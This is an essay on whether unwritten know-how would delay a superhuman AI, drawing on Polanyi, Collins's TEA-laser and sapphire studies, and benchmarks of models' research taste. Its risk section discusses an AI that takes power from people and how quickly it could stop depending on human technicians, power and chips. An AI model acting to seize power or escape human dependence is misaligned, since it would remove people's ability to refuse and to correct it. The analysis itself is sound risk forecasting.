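# Unwritten know-how as a limit on superhuman AI, and how to estimate the delay it causes

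## The dispute over unwritten know-how and AI power

Unwritten know-how, or tacit knowledge, is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. Welders and surgeons rely on it, and so do the firms and hospitals that employ them. Some writers think lacking it would hold back even an AI far smarter than any person, perhaps for decades. Others expect such an AI to learn it quickly or find ways to work without it.

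### What people know and cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, named this idea tacit knowledge. His remark that "we can know more than we can tell" comes from the opening of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist, who knows how to ride but cannot tell anyone how she keeps her balance. She may even ride perfectly well with a completely wrong theory of how she does it.

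*Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) quotes Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle. For a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn that keeps the cyclist from falling is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. A leaning bicycle stops falling further when the sideways acceleration of the turn, v²/r, equals g tan θ, where v is the speed, r the radius of the turn, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle of lean. So r = v²/(g tan θ). At a lean of five degrees, the turn must have a radius of about 19 metres at 4 metres per second and about 75 metres at 8 metres per second.

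Nobody learns to ride from this formula. Tsoukas, an organisation theorist, gives two reasons. A rule guides action only once the rider has absorbed it so thoroughly that she no longer thinks about it, and the formula omits many other details that she also copes with but could not name. The first reason rests on Polanyi's distinction between attending to a thing and relying on it. A carpenter attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer in his palm. If he starts attending to the hammer, his stroke goes wrong. An expert at work is therefore not attending to the details that a manual would have to list, which partly explains why experts write incomplete manuals. But this is a fact about human attention. A computer steering a bicycle could work out the formula hundreds of times a second, so a separate argument is needed to show that machines cannot use knowledge that people cannot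 put into words.

Tsoukas takes the strictest view of how much tacit knowledge people can put into words. He thinks they can only display it in what they do, and that management writers since the 1990s have misread Polanyi by treating it as something people can convert into explicit knowledge. Polanyi himself allowed a little more. He thought motion studies, in which an observer breaks a skill into its elementary movements, can identify some of what the performer was doing and help in training, although they never capture the knack of putting the movements together.

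On either view, people can still learn the skill. Polanyi wrote that a teacher's instructions leave a gap, and that a pupil who bridges it by his own effort discovers something the teacher was unable to tell him. Apprenticeship works this way. In a passage that appears in Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Polanyi describes the apprentice watching the master and unconsciously picking up the rules of the art, including rules the master does not know he follows. If Tsoukas is right, writing is the wrong channel for passing on the skill, but there may still be another, since other people can at least watch the skill being used.

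### Steel that only Bessemer could make

Polanyi thought that industry depended on the same kind of knowledge. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) quotes him on making cloth and steel. Both industries had a large written science by the 1950s, but in both he still found some "unspecifiable know-how" that was essential to efficient work and a good product. His view carries some weight because he had worked on industrial development before he moved to Manchester in 1933 and co-owned several patents.

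In the 1850s, for example, the English inventor Henry Bessemer patented a cheap way of making steel by blowing air through molten iron, and he sold licences to many ironmakers. They installed crucibles and blowers at great expense, but the process did not work. According to Today in Science History, Bessemer had to return the licence money and almost went broke. After many experiments, he found that all the iron his licensees used contained phosphorus, which makes steel brittle. The iron in his own first experiment happened to contain none. Advanced Materials & Processes, a metallurgists' magazine, attributes this to Swedish ore.

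Besides the phosphorus problem, the air blast left oxygen in the metal. EBSCO's summary of the history credits the metallurgist Robert Mushet with solving this in 1856 by adding manganese-rich pig iron. Mushet patented the remedy, and Bessemer could not use it in his process until 1859, after the patent had lapsed. Not everyone benefited at once from what Bessemer and Mushet had learned. An American company working a rival patent set up a pilot plant near Detroit in the 1860s and ran into the same quality problem, according to Advanced Materials & Processes.

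Bessemer could not tell his licensees about the phosphorus because he did not know about it. Once he knew, he could explain it in a sentence. Finding its source was harder. In his own account, reproduced in Bibliomania's *Bessemer steel and Colonel Eardley Wilmot*, he found that one company's mines at Workington yielded very pure ore, but its pig iron contained a lot of phosphorus. The contamination had to come from something the works routinely did during smelting. He asked the directors to let him see everything they were doing, and they sent for the furnace manager.

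Unwritten know-how therefore includes both skills that their owners cannot describe, like the cyclist's, and facts that anyone could write down once somebody had noticed them, like the one about phosphorus. The sociologist Harry Collins divides it into three kinds, and the differences between them matter a good deal for what a machine could acquire.

### Why it matters for AI risk

An AI that took power from people would still need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and somebody or something would have to make, repair and operate the equipment that supplies them. As long as people do this work, they can refuse to do it, and the AI still depends on them even if it can out-think them. How soon it could manage without people depends partly on how soon it could do the work of technicians and plant operators.

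A superhuman AI could draw on an enormous number of patents, manuals and journal papers, and a great deal of video. But if nobody has recorded a critical detail of a process, like the role of phosphorus in Bessemer's, an AI that has read every patent would start roughly where Bessemer's licensees did. It would also have to apply what it has read to a particular plant. Tsoukas gives the example of a map, which doesn't help a traveller who can't work out where he is on it.

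Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this gap would limit even a superintelligent AI. In his 2023 newsletter article *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he argued that a lot of economically significant knowledge is missing from public data sets because people carry it in their heads and companies keep it in private databases. Reading more would not supply it. A student who has reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks learns little from another 180. In a later newsletter article, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he emphasized experiment. Living organisms and battles are so complex that they keep surprising even the smartest people, so progress is often limited more by the time and resources that real-world experience takes than by a lack of intelligence.

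Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect the physical and social world to change slowly. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, summarises their essay as treating AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity. In the slides of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." That estimate includes the time that people and institutions take to adopt a new technology, so unwritten know-how accounts for only part of the delay. Much of the forecast could hold even if machines learned trades very quickly.

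On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think understanding is the scarce thing. Lee's later piece reviews their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and quotes the relevant passages. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the challenge of custom-made biology lies less in producing the tools than in understanding the design language of DNA and RNA, and their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligent AI "wouldn't take a week" to crack it. A tree is already a factory that copies itself and makes wood out of air. On their view, an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build self-copying factories for its own purposes, and would presumably have little need for human steelworkers' know-how.

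The 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a milder version of the same conclusion without relying on a leap in biology. It argues that remote office work is also full of tacit knowledge, so an AI that can do such work must already be good at acquiring it, and whatever one copy learns can be shared with all the others. In its account, making enough robots takes several years, and the lack of know-how adds fairly little to that time.

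Some of these writers use "quickly" to mean a week, for designing a genome, while others use it to mean several years, for rebuilding heavy industry. Treating the two as one forecast would mislead anyone who wants to know how much warning people would get.

### Bypass, delay and block

Part of the dispute comes from conflating three claims. The first is that an AI could *bypass* the know-how, meaning it would never need it. The second is that the know-how causes a *delay*, meaning the AI needs it and gets it late. The third is that the know-how is a *block*, meaning the AI needs it and can never get it.

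The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the wider debate, states the bypass claim most clearly. In an interview, Lee raised the objection that new machinery takes years of trial and error. According to Understanding AI, Bostrom granted the difficulty but replied that there are many possible designs for any purpose, and that a smarter designer would choose one that tolerates uncertainty. He compared it to Lego, where the bricks click into place and nobody has to measure them afterwards. Showing that this works for a given task requires producing such a design. The huge number of possible designs is a reason to expect that one exists, but we would still not know how much testing an AI would need to recognise it.

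Lee's own argument moves between the other two claims. He describes a delay when he calls real-world experiment slow and error-prone, and seems to describe a block when he writes that some systems are so complex that no one will ever fully understand or control them. That block is only on *full* understanding, which people have seldom needed. They bred wheat for thousands of years before anyone had heard of a gene. An AI that cannot predict a cell completely can still run experiments until it has a cell that does the job, so the question becomes how long the experiments take. The block Tsoukas describes is also limited. It is on putting skills into words, and it would prevent a learner from acquiring those skills only if the learner had nothing except words.

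Bypass and delay can both occur in a single industry. Bessemer's licensees were delayed. According to EBSCO, the Swedish ironmaster Göran Göransson avoided the brittleness by using ores low in phosphorus. This is close to a bypass, since he did not need to know how to make good steel from bad ore. A single verdict on all tacit knowledge would therefore be a mistake. An AI trying to run a power station might bypass most of the operators' skills and still be delayed for a long time by one it could not do without.

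The three claims also call for different evidence. One workable route is enough to refute the claim of a block, so that claim is hard to defend for a skill that ordinary people acquire every year. A claim of delay is of little use without an estimate of its length, because a delay of sixty years gives people much more time to respond than a delay of six weeks.

To estimate how long the delay would last, it helps to accept the AI side's main premise and assume a *superhuman learner*, an AI that learns any skill from less experience, or in less time, than the best people. If unwritten know-how slowed only poor learners, better AI would soon end the delay. Lee nearly accepts this premise, since he agrees that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. The AI systems of late 2026 only partly meet the assumption. They outdo the best mathematicians on some problems and do much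 skilled programming, but they learned these skills from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and robots are still worse than competent workers at most manual trades.

Even for such a learner, the length of the delay depends on several things. The first is what written instructions leave out and how hard the omissions are to discover. The next is which kinds of tacit knowledge a machine can acquire at all, and how much of the rest belongs to an organisation, with no single member who could explain it. The AI might hire people who have the know-how, or record them at work, which would leave it less to find out for itself. For what remains, the delay depends on how many physical trials (single attempts with an observable result) a fast learner needs, and how long they take when many run at once. Simulation may replace some trials, and copying may spare each new machine from repeating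 them, unless the machines differ too much for a copied skill to work. Some tasks will drop out because the AI can redesign the work. Only after considering all of these factors can we estimate the total delay in weeks or years and ask whether people could do anything useful with the time.

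## Finding out what the written record leaves out, in two laboratory cases

To estimate the delay for a particular project, we first need a list of what it requires beyond its documents. One way to get this list is to give competent people only the documents and see where they get stuck. Harry Collins, who has studied physicists at work since 1970, twice came across laboratories that were more or less testing themselves in this way.

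### The laser nobody could build from the journals

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed a new kind of carbon dioxide laser from Canada to Britain. Physicists wanted more power from gas lasers, which meant running them at higher pressure. But above a few thousandths of an atmosphere, the electric discharge that energises the gas usually turns into an arc, a narrow spark that misses most of it. The transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser, avoids this by sending a pulse across the gas rather than along it, and the pulse is so short that it ends before an arc can form. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The equipment was fairly cheap, at between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

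In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after Origin's announcement, Collins found two government and five university laboratories in Britain that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Most British physicists had first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A fuller article came out in *Applied Physics Letters* in June 1970, and about thirteen papers citing the original work then appeared every quarter. There were also preprints and internal reports. Several groups tried to build the laser from written material alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded.

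Every laboratory that got a working laser had dealt directly with a laboratory that already had one. Collins mapped twelve of these links. In four, someone moved temporarily between the laboratories, and the rest were visits and phone calls. The main source within Britain was a government defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon. The one Scottish university learned from Americans instead. One of its physicists described them as "one of our family" because they had trained in the same research group.

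Contact did not guarantee success. Visitors often went home, built a laser that failed, and had to phone or go back. One group outside the seven built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out what was wrong with it, and gave up. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times. They could ask a go-between questions, which readers of a journal article cannot do, so the missing knowledge was probably something people noticed only by building a laser.

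Collins described one such thing in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not how far apart they are. The capacitor is big and heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. Every wire has inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, and the long lead had too much for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because they had seen it done that way.

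Some of them had no idea why the frame was there. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's later work, objects that this hardly counts as tacit *knowledge*, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead and they just copied it. The objection seems right, and it helps with making the list. The builders who worked only from papers lacked a measurement of the apparatus, which a photograph with a ruler in it could have supplied. A reader who knew enough about fast electrical pulses might also have worked it out. A scientist at Origin did something similar when he realised, from previous experience, that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant.

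The builders could also be misled by requirements that were stricter than necessary. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A list of missing know-how therefore has to include which written requirements can be ignored.

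Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of Origin told Collins that what you publish is enough to show you've done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and the universities in particular saw one another as competitors. In 1974 Collins described the early articles as priority claims and little else, but in the 2021 interview he remembered very good information in the journals. If the articles were thin on purpose, the failures are evidence of secrecy and weaker evidence of the limits of writing.

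A later article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* would have made a better test, because it included scale drawings, photographs, electrode coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, and began by phoning its authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before anyone knew whether the laser would work.

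### The Q of sapphire

The second case comes from the search for gravitational waves. Physicists building detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time after being struck. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. It equals 2π times the energy stored in the vibration, divided by the energy lost in one cycle. For a vibration of frequency f, the amplitude after t seconds is the starting amplitude times e^(−πft/Q), so it halves every 0.22 Q/f seconds.

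*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes small sapphire cylinders that vibrated about 40,000 times a second. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting quality factors (Qs) of up to 4×10⁸ for about twenty years. At that value, the amplitude takes about 37 minutes to halve. The paper says the ringing lasts tens of years, which cannot be right at this frequency. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match these results, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had exceeded about 5×10⁷, at which the amplitude halves in under five minutes.

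To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber and sets it ringing with an electric field. He then switches the field off and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Energy leaks into the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and each leak lowers the reading. It is very hard to get too high a reading by accident. To get a high Q from a good crystal, the experimenter therefore has to remove one leak after another.

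In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon after, one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow physicists tried twenty different suspensions, each at several pressures, but never measured a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they finally emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

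He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first outside Moscow. A sample of American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, so the Russian crystals did not explain the high Q. By September, a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, according to an earlier version of the paper, Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000).

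The Glasgow group had learned several things from watching Checkhov:

| | Glasgow's practice before | Checkhov's practice | Why it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping out the chamber | About two and a half hours before each run | Half that, leaving 10 to 100 times more air | More runs in a day, with the best vacuum saved for the final measurement |
| Length of thread | About as long as in a full-size detector | As short as possible | The thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy |
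| Material of thread | Steel piano wire | Very fine Chinese silk | Silk compresses, so the clamp had to be less exact |
| Grease between thread and crystal | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own skin | Less friction |
| Persistence | Tempted to accept a Q once several runs in a morning agreed | Kept going for days, changing the settings by tiny amounts | Runs can agree because they all leak in the same way |

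To apply the lard, Checkhov greased a thicker Italian thread, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it. He then took the crystal down and hung it again on the fine silk, which sat in the thin ring of grease that the thicker thread had left. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. To apply skin grease, he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists began using grease from behind the ear, found that only some of them had suitable skin, and started writing notebook entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease."

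### What a reader, a camera or a notebook would have caught

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that pass between laboratories through personal contact, a list he made before he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Concealed knowledge* is what people keep to themselves, or what journals have no room for. *Mismatched salience* occurs when the expert and the learner focus on different variables, out of the indefinite number that might matter in a difficult experiment. The expert then doesn't realise he needs to mention something, and the learner doesn't know to ask.

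Collins puts the pumping time and the length of the thread under one or both of these headings. Readers had little chance of learning the pumping time, since published papers are unlikely to give the pressure used in exploratory runs. They could have found it immediately in a notebook that recorded the time and pressure of every run. The thread is a more awkward example for Collins, because a 1985 book by Braginsky and two colleagues contains a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread. He points out that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. But a reader willing to build it exactly as drawn would have had this part of the answer fourteen years earlier.

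The same book recommends "a fatty film (e.g., pork fat)" where the thread touches the crystal, so the need for grease was in print too, but not how much to use. Collins treats this partly as *ostensive knowledge*, which words, diagrams and photographs cannot convey but an expert can pass on by pointing, demonstrating or letting the learner feel. During one run that Collins watched, the Q came out slightly low, and a Glasgow physicist blamed the crystal's band of grease, which had looked a bit thin to him. He said he had a feel for what was enough.

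It's less clear that a camera would have failed here. Nobody would learn much from one photograph of a greased crystal, but a good learner might come to see what the physicist saw from a few hundred close-ups, each paired with the resulting Q. A sensitive enough balance might make the pictures unnecessary, since people may lack words for an amount of lard and still be able to measure it. Another of Collins's examples of ostensive knowledge is the care that the clamp needs. A film of Checkhov readjusting it repeatedly for days would have shown this, as would a notebook listing every adjustment.

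*Unrecognised knowledge* is something the expert does without realising that it matters, and that the learner picks up as a habit. The short lead on the TEA laser is an example, and Collins thinks the thread, the clamp and the grease partly are too. Readers cannot learn such things because nobody knew to write them down. They appear in a notebook only if its owner records details that seem irrelevant. A camera pointed the right way will record them regardless, but whoever studies the film still has to work out which of the many visible details mattered. For that they would need films of failures as well, or the chance to try things for themselves.

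Collins's last category is *uncognizable knowledge*. It covers abilities, such as speaking grammatically, that people have without knowing how they do it and pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. He leaves open whether science will eventually explain them. He found no sign that any such knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of experimental physics. The sapphire case therefore does not show whether a machine would have trouble acquiring that language.

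Even a published account of the missing know-how can mislead. *A little knowledge*, a 2014 editorial in Nature, reports that Western researchers struggled for years with various lubricants until they realised the Russian was using grease from his nose and ear. In Collins's account, the Russian used lard and skin grease interchangeably. Someone listing the missing know-how from the editorial would think the experiment depended on the right person's skin grease, and would leave out the short thread, the quicker pumping and the patience.

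### How much of the delay to blame on tacit knowledge

Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay in the sapphire case to tacit knowledge. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, and people who doubt a result give up sooner on reproducing it. The Moscow group also let people think that it might have special crystals developed for military use, so a laboratory that got a low Q could not tell whether its technique or its sapphire was at fault. Glasgow succeeded about a year after its first visit to Moscow, and the two groups worked together for only about three weeks of that year. The three weeks spent on the bad crystal were largely due to a wrong number, when the correct one was in a notebook in Moscow.

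The visits first made the Glasgow physicists trust Checkhov. They had still never seen a high Q, but they had watched him predict which changes would improve or worsen a reading, so they kept going. An AI trying to reproduce a reported result would also have to decide how long to persist. Collins suggests that scientists could make this decision easier by reporting how many attempts a result took. His invented example is a measurement that first took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and now takes about seven two-hour runs. A reader could use a two-sentence report like this to judge whether to give up after twenty failures.

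Groups usually got the know-how by visiting an expert, but a competent group could sometimes reinvent what it had not been told. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian results using tungsten wire. Grimbledon and a French laboratory built the more advanced version of the TEA laser no more than six months after Origin.

Both cases involve only a few small groups, and Collins admits that the TEA laser was probably unusually good for illustrating his thesis, because the field was so new that few people could have learned the craft in their training. He found most of his laboratories by asking them who else was building the laser. This method could easily miss somebody working alone from the journals, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations. He found nobody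 he had missed. A harder problem is that the laboratories that arranged visits may also have been the ones that tried hardest, so some of the success attributed to contact may be due to effort.

### How a craft becomes routine

The list of missing know-how also shrinks with time. Collins describes four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. People meet and watch one another, and so learn things that had not been obvious to them. Scientists understand the procedure better, notice what they had been doing without realizing it, and can then write it down. Know-how that nobody can yet explain spreads through a community by contact until most members have it. Finally, somebody may build the procedure into easy-to-use equipment, so that users no longer need the know-how.

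By 2003, some of the know-how behind the sapphire measurement had been written down. *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting* (Willems and Busby, 2003) describes tests at Caltech of two 40-kilogram sapphire cylinders for LIGO, the American gravitational-wave project, which measured Qs of at least 200 million in both. Willems and Busby mention in passing that they polished the suspension wires and greased them with lard, a detail that Glasgow researchers had learned to take seriously only by watching Checkhov. They don't say how much lard they used, but they were writing for colleagues who could ask them. An AI trying to run equipment that thousands of people have operated for decades would probably find more of what it needs in the manuals, or built into the machines, than one trying to reproduce last year's experiment.

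## Which kinds of tacit knowledge a machine can acquire

Two pieces of missing know-how can look alike on a list but take very different amounts of time to acquire. Anyone can state the right length of a thread in one sentence once somebody has noticed that it matters, but a physicist may need years of seminars to develop a sense of which papers to ignore. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds by the reason nobody has written it down.

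### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

*Relational tacit knowledge* is know-how that somebody could write down but nobody has, because it is secret, taken for granted or unnoticed. The obstacle lies in the relations between people, meaning who talks to whom and what each assumes the other already knows. The short lead on the TEA laser is an example. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, point out that details like this eventually get written down, but new inventions keep bringing new ones. An AI that had read everything published would still lack what laboratories had worked out but not yet published.

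A machine can get relational knowledge by ordinary inquiry, without belonging to the community that holds it. It can ask the people who built the apparatus, watch them build another, or change one thing at a time and observe the result. How much effort this takes depends on whether people will answer and, if they won't, on how many trials the machine needs.

*Somatic tacit knowledge* is know-how held in the body and nervous system, such as how to balance a bicycle. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) summarises Collins's reasoning that physics can fully explain how a cyclist stays up, and that the only reason people can't use the rules is that they can't calculate fast enough. By this reasoning, a machine need not have the same limit.

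Cheng thinks Collins has the reason wrong, and gives the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. Cook Ding's best cut depends at each moment on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on his blade and other things, and the best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng argues that no set of if-then rules could capture variables coupled in this way. That may be true of if-then rules, but a formula can relate several continuous variables in one line, as the formula for the radius of a bicycle's turn does. The dispute also makes little difference to whether machines can acquire such skills, since Cheng notes that robots have made their real progress on them through trial and error and imitation, without anyone writing the rules. A machine still needs a body with good enough sensors and grip, and practice in using it.

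*Collective tacit knowledge* belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part, as a physicist learns what counts as a serious result. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares a person to a thermometer in a liquid, because a person's fluency in a language depends on the surrounding society just as the reading depends on the liquid. Children learn language and a moral code at home and more specialised things at school, and may later enter a trade or a science with its own ways of talking and judging. Outsiders who try to write this knowledge down as rules miss a good deal, including when members consider it legitimate to break the rules. Collins expects collective tacit knowledge to be the lasting barrier for machines.

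### The same movement or the right one

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between two kinds of action. In a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a salute, anyone who repeats the movement has repeated the action. The right movement for a *polimorphic* action, such as a greeting, depends on the social situation. Someone who greets a judge in court the way he greets a friend in the pub may seem joking, hostile or mad.

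A machine can perform a mimeomorphic action without knowing anything about society. The action may still require physical adjustments, as when a robot tightens bolts that are never in quite the same place, but these don't make it polimorphic. Many jobs include both kinds of action. A plant operator's closing of a valve is mimeomorphic, but her decision about whether to wake the manager over a small leak is polimorphic, because the right answer depends on the manager, the plant's recent history and what her colleagues would think of her.

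Collins and Thorne describe molecular biology as a *hypernormal* science, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures by the end of their doctorates that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not do valuable research in the field. This weakens the hope that collective knowledge will hold back a dangerous AI, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to act through biology.

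### A fringe paper and a game show

To show what machines lack, Collins and Thorne return to a study in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. The paper was a radical attack on the standard detectors, which send light down evacuated tubes. One physicist praised the text, equations and figures, adding, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still recognised the paper as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

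From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins put together eight reasons:

- Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
- Something about the style was off, in a way they could not fully spell out.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
- He had little record of scientific accomplishment.
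- The authors in and around the journal were a closed circle who cited one another.
- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

The first reason is Collins's own, and the physicists supplied the rest.

Collins and Thorne call these criteria almost entirely tacit. They think physicists absorb them mainly by talking to one another in small closed groups, and language models don't take part in those conversations. Yet a program with a citation database could check at least four of the eight: the journal's standing, the author's record, his earlier articles and the circle of citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might come across similar criteria in written sources. They object that a filter based on what is statistically common would rule out every radical idea, whereas physicists will give even a wild idea a brief hearing. Joe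 Weber got one when he claimed that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed. But physicists give such hearings especially to people who have earned their respect, and there is plenty of printed evidence of a scientist's reputation. Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to a model, so they have not shown that one would have been fooled.

Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version with glass doors, and it recommended switching even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models answered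 correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, and that the models' reasoning had not improved.

Collins and Thorne then wrote a version that nobody had discussed, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In late April 2025 they gave it to 20 models and chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. All 20 advised the contestant to switch boxes to try to win the car. They also got 14 replies from people, and excluded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat and needs no petrol. Someone who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one.

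Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to get cleverer only because people do, and that this technology will not exceed human understanding. Their experiment can't support conclusions that strong. In the modified puzzle, survivors of an apocalypse had agreed to play "the Monty Hall game", in which the car is the prize, so a model that answered as if the contestant wanted the car was not clearly wrong. The human participants had just had the original problem explained to them, and most of us would look for a catch if we then heard it again with an apocalypse added.

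The models were also several generations older than those of late 2026. Trying the same prompt on newer ones would provide little evidence, because Collins and Thorne predicted that models would learn to handle it within a year or two of publication. A better answer now would be consistent with both their explanation and the view that models have become better at reasoning. Only new puzzles could distinguish between the two. Mathematics is harder for them to explain, since AI has solved problems for which no human text contained the answer. They would probably reply that mathematics has fixed rules, under which they expected machines to do well.

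### Judging what a community values

Research on AI safety provides a more direct test with later models. Many of its questions have no measurable right answer, so researchers rely on one another's judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other with strong confidence.

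Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than a coin toss, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The test is small, however. Someone guessing at random on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, and these pairs aren't independent, because they draw on only 50 proposals. Part of Fable 5's shortfall also comes from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It must have agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of these, since it agreed on 69% of the other 74 and 60% overall. Baig and colleagues found that, on pairs like these, models put too much weight on how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions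 not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so their errors there look more like a failure to follow an instruction than a lack of taste.

Before discussion, the human researchers' preferences in *TASTE* matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since the figure afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after talking. If safety research has a shared sense of quality, it seems to cover only the clearer cases. The conversations lasted only an hour, though, so they don't show whether an apprenticeship would produce more agreement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought both the people and the models had too little to go on, since the people had about ten minutes per proposal and the models had no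 web search.

A much larger benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models, which had access only to the literature up to 2025, with what four research communities went on to publish. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they marked the AI proposals down most on expected success, and the ideas that no human paper shared did worst. These ratings count against reading the difference in approaches as a sign of originality, but they are only predictions, since nobody had run the experiments.

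There is evidence, however, that a machine can learn some of a community's unwritten preferences from its past decisions. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted and which jokes readers voted for. They built one set of predictors from criteria that people can state in words or check with a program, and trained a second set directly on the texts and judgements. The second set predicted better in all seven fields, so it had learned something that the stated criteria left out.

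The gap between the two tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, as we would expect from Collins's account. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, only that they tested many other explanations for it. If it is, a fairly small language model learned part of what a community knows without any contact with its members. In most cases, though, the model had thousands of recorded verdicts to learn from, and a new field or a single factory may have very few.

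### Whether a machine has to take part

Collins used to argue that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, could never master human language unless the AI took part in society. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the book in which Collins made this argument. In one of Collins's demonstrations with Google Translate, the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" survived translation into Hindi or Afrikaans and back, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg."

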